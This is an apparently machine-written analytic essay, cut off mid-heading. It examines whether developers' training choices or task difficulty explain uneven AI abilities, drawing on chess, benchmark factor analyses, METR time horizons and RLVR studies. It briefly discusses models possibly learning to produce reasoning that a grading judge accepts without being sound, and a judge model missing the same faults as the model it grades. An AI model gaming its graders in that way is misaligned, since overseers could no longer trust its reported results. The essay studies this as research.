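Karpathy did not state this formula on stage, and it is a stronger claim, and harder to defend, than his spoken version, "verifiable" plus "labs care". Because the formula multiplies its factors, it implies that a model could never be unusually good at a task with no economic value, however hard a lab trained it. Chess, which Karpathy used as an example in the same talk, is close to a counterexample, since few businesses pay a chatbot to play it. The formula also counts economic value twice, because that value matters mostly by attracting labs' attention, which is already a factor.

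### A fixed budget of training

Developers' choices matter most if training one skill leaves less for the others. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to prove when this happens. (Peng Wei, the second author, is not the Jason Wei who proposed verifier's law.)

In their model, training is a long series of small steps. At step *t*, the training algorithm computes the gradient *g*ₜ, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Each skill *i* has a score *C*ᵢ that depends on the weights, so there is also a direction, ∇*C*ᵢ, that would raise that score fastest. A step improves the skill to the extent that it points that way. Skill *i*'s share of the step is

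*E*ᵢ(*t*) = |⟨∇*C*ᵢ, *g*ₜ⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇*C*ⱼ, *g*ₜ⟩|,

where the angle brackets measure how far two directions line up. The shares of all the skills add up to 1. Now let *B*, the budget, be the total length of all the steps in a training run, and let *W*ᵢ be the part of it that went to skill *i*, which is each step's length multiplied by the skill's share and then added up. The parts sum to *B*.

Under the trade-off theorem, apart from small errors, each skill gains at least *αW*ᵢ and all the skills together gain at most *βB*, where *α* and *β* are constants. Suppose the budget is 100, *α* is 1, and coding, mathematics and prose receive 50, 30 and 20. If the developer raises coding to 70, mathematics and prose share the remaining 30, and their combined guaranteed gain falls from 50 to 30.

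A skill's guaranteed gain can fall without its actual gain falling. Shu and Wei account for this with a coupling coefficient, the cosine of the angle between the directions that improve two skills. When it is close to 1, nearly every step that improves coding also improves mathematics, and when it is negative, progress on one damages the other. The shares don't show this difference, because two perfectly coupled skills each get a share of one half, as if they were competing, although improving one takes nothing from the other. How much improving one skill holds back another therefore depends on how they are coupled in real models, which the theorem can't determine.

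The theorem also relies on assumptions that exclude much of what is in dispute. It assumes that no step makes any of the skills worse, but DeepSeek's reinforcement learning lowered the IFEval score. The theorem also uses the same *α* and *β* for every skill. A hard skill is roughly one that improves little for a given amount of training, so using the same constants limits in advance how much skills can differ in difficulty.

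Shu and Wei report no measurements, but they list five testable predictions. One is that uneven updates early in training should forecast uneven abilities later, and do so better than the model's size does. Even if all five held up, they wouldn't show that developers decide the outcome. In this theory, updates go to whatever reduces the error efficiently, which depends partly on the developer's objective and partly on the available data and which patterns are easy to learn. An easy skill can therefore absorb a large share of training without anybody choosing it. Developers can, however, add an objective for a neglected skill, and Shu and Wei prove that a heavy enough weight on it will raise that skill's share.

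### Which tasks researchers find interesting

*Moravec's paradox*, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988, is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as logic, are easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard for them. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it mainly reflects what AI researchers consider worth working on.

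Narayanan sorts tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is. They also mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. They focus instead on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

This can greatly change the apparent pattern. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four groups, difficulty for people would be uncorrelated with difficulty for AI. But if researchers discussed only the two groups where people and machines differ, those 50 tasks would show a perfect negative correlation, and the paradox would look like a general rule.

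Narayanan's history of computer vision also supports the developer-centered view. Until about 2012, when its accuracy rose sharply, object recognition looked like a textbook case of a task that is hard for machines. The main scientific ideas behind that improvement already existed when Moravec wrote, but researchers had not yet applied them on graphics processors, the chips that made large-scale training practical. So a task can seem intrinsically hard for decades because it lacks resources, though in this case suitable hardware had to exist before anyone could choose to use it.

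The argument about the four groups supports the developer-centered view only indirectly. If researchers talk about an unrepresentative set of tasks, people will get the wrong idea of where AI is strong, but this doesn't change what models can do, whereas choosing what to train on does. One of Narayanan's examples even counts against the view. Playing soccer is easy for people and hard for AI, and Narayanan says researchers find such tasks extremely interesting, but years of interest haven't solved them. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on researchers' tastes. It argues that evolution has had a very long time to refine abilities like vision, so machines should have trouble matching people at them.

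### Chess

Labs publish little about what they train on, so it is easy to explain a model's strengths and weaknesses after the fact by assuming that its developer cared about some skills and not others. Chess is one of the few cases where the developer's choices are documented.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of developers' choice of targets from that of checkability. A program can instantly check whether a move is legal, a chess engine can rate it, and developers can restart a game as often as they like. If checkability were enough, chess would be one of every language model's best skills.

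Small networks trained to play chess do it very well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on data from 10 million chess games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) did something similar with a Llama model. General-purpose models played far worse until recently. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested leading reasoning models against a chess engine with adjustable strength. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 language models played more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

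*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), the newest of these studies, rates more recent models and introduces a model called QUEEN, which joins a small language model to a network from a chess engine. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) reports an older result. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 10 points in every 11 games.

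| System | Built for chess? | Estimated Elo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | No | 758 | *LLM CHESS* |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 1,750 | Acher |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 2,071 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 2,201 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Llama model trained on chess | Yes | 2,630 | *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* |
| QUEEN | Yes | 2,697 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
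| Largest transformer trained on 10 million games | Yes | 2,895 | *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* |

These ratings were measured against different opponents and with different methods, so small differences between studies mean little. For example, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869 on another leaderboard, where it was the best of 265 models. But the 496-point gap between QUEEN and Gemini comes from a single study, and it implies that QUEEN would score about 95% against Gemini. QUEEN has about 4 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the number Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the frontier models.

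So transformers can learn chess very well, but the large general models of 2025 and 2026 mostly hadn't. Neither the difficulty of chess nor a lack of verifiers explains this, so developers' choices are the obvious candidate. QUEEN also shows how much a language model can improve when it is trained for chess. Its model started with little or no training in the game. In each round, the system analyzed the positions its best candidate moves would lead to, combined the results into an explanation of the current position, and learned from that explanation. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

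However, the model included the chess-engine network from the start, and without it the model's rating is only 514. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, ordinary language models trained to play chess have become only modest players. Karpathy's advice to the founders may therefore be too optimistic for some checkable tasks. *ChessArena* reports a somewhat better result. Extra training on chess brought a model with 8 billion weights close to the level of much larger reasoning models, although those were not strong players either.

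Karpathy's understanding was that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because somebody at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess to the pretraining text, although people took the improvement for general progress. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, partly confirms this. An appendix states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1,800 or higher, so somebody at OpenAI had evidently thought about which games to use. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or compare GPT-4 with a model trained without them, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

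Older models complicate the story further. In 2023, Carlini reported that people had discovered that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing English text, played chess about as well as a skilled human. Acher's estimate of 1,750 is for this model, which still made illegal moves in 16% of its games. Acher found the chat version of GPT-4 more brittle, even though GPT-4 had been trained on those expert games.

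A year later, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still far ahead of the rest. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum post about the test, lists four possible explanations. One is that the training data contained more chess games. Another is that large base models can play chess but lose the ability when developers train them to follow instructions. Dynomight later suspected the chat format most of all, as Willison (2024) explains. A model that continues text can extend a written record of a game, but it plays much worse when the same game is presented as a conversation.

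If that is right, some of the weakness at chess was a side effect of training the model to hold a conversation. Developers' decisions still shaped what the model was good at, but nobody had chosen chess as a target or rejected it.

It isn't clear what lifted general models from o3's 758 to over 2,000. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents the chess results of the company's Gemini 3 models as a sign of how fast models are progressing. Google also runs the leaderboard, which gives it a reason to train for chess. Outsiders can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether the models learned to think ahead in general or were just trained heavily on chess.

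### Removing hacking from Kimi

A rarer kind of evidence comes from removing a subject from training. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

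The fall in the score supports the developer-centered view. The test was as easy to mark as before, and hacking had not become harder, but the score dropped because the company decided to leave something out. The 9.5-point drop is also larger than it looks, because the share of the test the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

But Kimi kept most of the skill. It had gained 57.5 points since K3, and the removal reversed about a sixth of that gain. Moonshot may have missed some of the relevant material, which is hard to separate from ordinary writing about computer security. More probably, much of hacking is reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked, and training a model to program well trains those abilities too. In Shu and Wei's terms, programming and hacking are strongly coupled.

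A defender of the view could answer that Moonshot also chose to train for programming, so the remaining 48 points are still a result of target selection. That may be true, but it makes the view much harder to refute. If every skill related to a trained one counts as a result of the lab's choices, almost everything will count. The more useful version of the view is that a lab's choice of tasks makes a large difference to performance on those tasks in particular. For hacking, the specific material accounted for 9.5 of the 57.5 points the model gained on the test.

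Anthropic's decisions about Fable may also have helped shape the strengths and weaknesses of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an allegation by Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's best answers. The article says this training may explain K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws.

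### Whether difficulty picks the targets

The main objection to this view is that labs prefer tasks already within a model's reach, so difficulty may determine what they target. Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks are easy and gain 30 points with each new model, while the other half gain 5, whether or not developers target them. If developers target only the easy tasks, the targeted tasks will gain 30 points and the others 5. This will look like strong evidence that targeting works, even though it had no effect.

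People who stress developers' choices have described this mechanism themselves. Karpathy told the Sequoia audience that verifiability makes a task tractable, which gives labs a good reason to prefer verifiable tasks. Narayanan notes that serious researchers tend to avoid NP-complete problems, for which there are strong mathematical reasons to doubt that any fast, exact method exists. They work on easier, approximate versions instead. The difficulty of the exact versions, rather than researchers' neglect, explains why AI is bad at them.

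The objection is probably right about much of the broad pattern, but choice can still matter when difficulty influences it. If labs avoid a task because it looks hard, and models stay weak at it partly for that reason, a lab that tried it anyway could still make progress. Computer vision before 2012 may have been like this. The cause of labs' preference matters a great deal for explaining why models are strong at code in general, but to someone deciding what to train next, it matters less than whether training on a given task will work.

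The most useful cases for testing this view are those where developers chose targets for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Moonshot removed cyberattack material because it was dangerous, which had a modest effect. Developers neglected the programming language Whitespace because it has no commercial use, but this neglect mattered less than the first scores suggested, since GPT-5.4 mastered the language once it had an interpreter. QUEEN's 915 points are the largest of the three effects, but they depended on a chess engine that already played at a near-superhuman level.

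A developer could test this view more cleanly by listing 40 checkable tasks that a model already solves 5% to 10% of the time and training it with reinforcement learning on only 20 of them, chosen at random. If only those 20 improve, then developers' choices decide where models excel, at least among tasks the model can already sometimes solve. If all 40 improve by similar amounts, the choice hardly matters. If some of the chosen 20 barely improve after the same amount of training as the others, those tasks are intrinsically harder for the model.

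## The view that general ability rises together and difficulty sets the order

A rival view is that better training improves a model at most tasks at once, and that the model can do a task once its general ability passes the level the task demands. On this view, developers influence how fast models become able to do new tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks determines the order.

### Scores that rise and fall together

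A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding too. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. One would expect a bigger gap if developers had to improve each skill separately.

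Researchers often summarize patterns like this with *principal component analysis*, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for every benchmark. If scores on the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, the points would all lie on a line, and a model's position along it would give you all its scores. The method finds the direction in which the points spread out most, which is the first component, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and its share of the variance is the fraction of the total spread it accounts for.

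Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model gets a high value by doing well at everything. The second component is barely distinguishable from what random numbers would produce. It has positive weights on office work and computer use, and negative ones on video questions and the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Many models hadn't taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

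Other analyses find an even larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed only the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

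These percentages mostly restate the correlations. If every pair of *p* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance would be

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*.

The average correlation between Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair were correlated at that level, the first component would explain 81% of the variance, very close to the share Zhu found. So a large first component follows from the high correlations and isn't separate evidence that a single ability lies behind the scores.

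Zhu's most useful result for this view concerns four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they formed no factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A simple average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variance in these four. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, so there is some structure that a single number misses, but not much. (Even that gain appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fit best. Methods based on decision trees reversed it.)

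### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this agreement to build a measuring scale, and Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks, so no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The index combines 41 benchmarks, using the scores of models that took more than one of them to estimate how hard each benchmark is.

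The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. A model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*, its slope, determines how sharply scores change near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers at once from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

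The formula gives each model only one capability number, so it can't represent a model that is unusually good at mathematics compared with other subjects. Epoch AI nonetheless reports that predicted scores match actual scores very well. This is good evidence that different companies' models master benchmarks in roughly the same order, as the difficulty view predicts.

However, Epoch AI infers *D* from how models do after their developers have trained them, so it isn't the same as intrinsic difficulty. If every developer neglected a task, models would do badly at it, and its *D* would be high even if the task were easy to learn. The index therefore can't show whether the order comes from the tasks themselves or from developers' shared priorities.

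### Why a common factor might appear

Epoch AI's analysis describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, every skill needs its own work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that do many things. Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models then weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. But this component was only borderline significant, and even a strong general ability would leave room for some specialization.

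Time is another likely cause of the correlation between benchmark scores. Newer models use more computing power, better data and more post-training, and they beat older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that any two benchmarks will appear correlated if they cover models released years apart. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because the sample was small, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, so the result can't show whether scores rise together because of general ability or because developers work on more skills every year.

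An analysis can find only the abilities that its benchmarks test, and those are mostly abilities a program can score. One earlier study found three factors, while another found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. If models' skill at writing comic sketches had little to do with their skill at mathematics, a set of benchmarks without comic sketches could not reveal it.

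The general factor also can't explain why one model is better at some tasks than at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, and correlations don't measure the gaps between them. Suppose three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% at mathematics and 10%, 15% and 20% at counting mugs. The correlation is perfect, yet the gap doubles from 30 points to 60. Like most researchers who do this kind of analysis, Zhu first subtracts each benchmark's average, which removes such gaps.

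Epoch AI suggests testing an unusual skill on a benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data, to see whether it follows the general factor. The esoteric programming languages come fairly close to such a test. Given tools, GPT-5.4 did far better in them than the weaker Kimi K2.5, as general ability predicts. In chess in 2024, however, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct easily outplayed models that were better at almost everything else.

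### The time a task takes people

To show that difficulty sets the order, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how models perform. The best-known candidate is the time a task takes a skilled person. METR, a research nonprofit, uses it to measure a model's 50% *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It isn't how long the model can run on its own, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

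METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then try the same tasks, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

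The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*). In METR's original tasks *b* averaged about 0.6, so each doubling in length cut the odds of success by about 45%. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

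METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to just over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put those skills about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

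On the difficulty view, this pattern appears because general progress raises most skills at a similar speed and harder skills start from a lower level. But the same pattern would appear if developers had started working on computer use two years after mathematics. METR also warns that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning, and that people may create benchmarks in areas where they expect quick progress. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's graph, went further in a reply in the AI newsletter Transformer, arguing that the leading labs are "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". If he is right, similar growth in several domains is weak evidence of general progress.

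The result also depends on METR's tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that frontier progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks. METR (2026) later enlarged its task set, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the margins of error overlap.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI. They reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single curve for all the models instead, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 20-minute task was hardly harder for the models than a 3-minute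 one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

The bent curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Outside the flat stretch, the time a task takes people was a good guide to its difficulty. This strongly supports the view within software, because the human times were set without using the models' results.

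Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore shows much the same thing as a capability index, but in more intuitive units. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that one ability number per model is enough, so their analysis doesn't show that it is.

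Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose time horizon is a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length captured all of a task's difficulty, GPT-5's chance of success should have been fairly similar on each. Something besides length made a large and consistent difference, which could be another kind of difficulty or what GPT-5 had been trained on.

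### Tasks that people grade

The time a task takes a human predicts AI success much less well outside software. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged how 41 models handled over 6,000 kinds of text-based work. The workers rated 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Under the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, the same increase would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

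In METR's units, the slope in the workers' ratings is about 0.08 per doubling. METR considers a time horizon meaningless for a benchmark if most models have slopes below 0.25. Mertens and colleagues' reported slope combines all the models, but few were much steeper when fitted separately. Mistakes in the workers' time estimates don't seem to explain the difference either, since the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. The difference probably arises because a long software task contains many steps that can each go wrong, while a long report may take a person hours mainly because there is a lot to write.

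The same ratings also support the view that abilities rise together. Newer models did better on both short and long tasks, and by similar amounts in most kinds of job. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. People graded this work, so the gains weren't confined to tasks with an automatic verifier.

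Developers had invested heavily in coding, but the results by type of job show no visible peak in computing work, which counts against the view that developers' priorities alone decide where models excel. Models succeeded on 55.6% of tasks from computing and mathematical jobs, which is below average, and on 69% of those from installation, maintenance and repair. The computing tasks were longer, at about 20 hours on average compared with 5, but length made so little difference in these data that it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Workers in different fields may also have applied different standards, and the models had to reply in at most 700 words of text, which left most of what a coding agent can do untested.

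The study may also make models look less uneven than they are. Before the survey, Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 select tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. That removed many of the tasks models are worst at. The prompts also included all the information needed, but in a real job, finding that information is often the hard part.

### Anthropic and Ord on skills without a verifier

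*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay that Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026, makes the broadest claim for general progress. The essay discusses whether AI could soon design its own successors. In explaining why it doesn't expect progress to stall, Anthropic says that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". Readers took this to mean that all the skills Anthropic tracks are rising on one curve. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that tasks without an automatic check follow a different curve, which levels off at a lower plateau.

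Anthropic's sentence could also mean only that each skill has kept improving without leveling off yet. If so, the evidence so far can't settle the disagreement. Suppose that checked skills level off at 100% and unchecked ones at 70%, and that both grow at the same pace. When the checked skills reach 20%, the unchecked ones will be at 14% and both will still be speeding up, so an observer would see two similar curves and no sign of a plateau.

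Some of the data in the essay comes from later on the curve. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. If the scores are right, any plateau for those tasks must be higher than 76%. But another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may have missed the same faults as the model that did the work.

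The essay's evidence on research judgment is more mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing goals and acknowledges that the judgment of a great researcher might not come from more computing power and data.

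METR's results give Ord's side some support. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. This shows that agents are currently worse at work that can't be scored automatically, but their performance on it could still catch up. To find out whether it is only delayed or has plateaued, researchers would have to track such work, including the kind in METR's November 2026 judgment tasks, over several generations of models.

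The workers' ratings cover several generations and show no plateau, but they end in 2025 with success rates of around 70%, too low to rule out a limit at 80% or 90%. Mertens and colleagues project rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace. That forecast isn't evidence against Ord, because they fitted a curve whose formula sets the ceiling at 100%.

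## Does training on checked answers add ability or bring out what was there?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) achieves, even where a program can check every answer. It may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, which *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls *capability creation*. Or it may only make the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which is *elicitation*.

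The answer affects how much developers' choice of targets can explain where models excel. If RLVR only elicits existing ability, pretraining data and task difficulty limit how good a model can get, and a lab that builds training environments for spreadsheets can only bring out skill the model already has. If RLVR adds ability, the lab can also raise that limit.

### Giving a model more tries

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When *k* is large, a problem can count as solved even if the model rarely gets it right, so the score indicates which problems the model can solve, however unreliably. If the success rate on a single try is *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, as it is for groups of attempts in training.

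Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 80% of the problems on 60% of attempts and never solves the other 20%.

| Tries (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The trained model looks nearly ten times better than the base model on a single try. But the base model overtakes it at 32 tries, because the trained model can no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

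To reduce the role of luck, researchers draw more attempts than they need and work out how often a random *k* of them would include a success. If *c* of *n* attempts are correct, the estimate is

1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*).

With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

The number of tries a model gets matters. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited tries. Taken literally, that set includes nearly every problem, because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability. In practice, the dispute is about what a model can solve in the few hundred or few thousand tries that researchers can run.

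### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models behave like the ones in the table. They compared base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with RLVR on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. The pattern was much the same for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

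Yue and colleagues also tracked a model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling. Training shifts probability toward whatever has succeeded, so a rare approach that works only on a few hard problems can disappear. Making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the loss.

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of these, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, the contest on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, the same was true for five of six. The researchers also found that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they tested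 this on only two problems.

By contrast, when a small Qwen model learned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, it scored higher than its base version however many tries it was given. The small model could therefore have more ability than its base version had, but RLVR had not added it.

Factual questions fit the elicitation account even better. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made models much better at trivia within 64 tries, but their lead over models without this training shrank as the number of tries approached 256. The training mostly helped models retrieve facts they had already learned.

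### Right answers for wrong reasons

AIME is a poor test at large *k* because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and in 128 tries about 12% of the time. A language model can usually rule out many of the thousand numbers, so its guesses would succeed more often than random ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made from it by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up with enough tries when only the answer counted, as Yue and colleagues had found, but when the reasoning counted too, the trained model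 stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 tries. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which was held too late for its problems to be in the base model's training data.

This doesn't hold on every benchmark. On easier ones, the base model found sound solutions within a few tries, so there was little left to gain. The trained model also showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva having many physics problems with free-form answers, while the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

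Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding right answers also improves, on average, the ungraded reasoning behind them, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts are sound, that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and that unsound ones do so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41. After the usual step of subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.00 and unsound ones about −0.43, so training favors sound reasoning.

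The effect stops once every attempt in a group is right and the scores no longer differ. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time, but on a typical problem, about 30% of those correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

The main weakness of this study is its judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it on each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but they acknowledge that the trained model may only have learned to write reasoning in which this judge detects no errors.

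In programming, a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it was trained from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming, even when both had many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse on the same benchmark with different trained models. Both teams used unit tests as the verifier, so the difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models.

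### Training for longer

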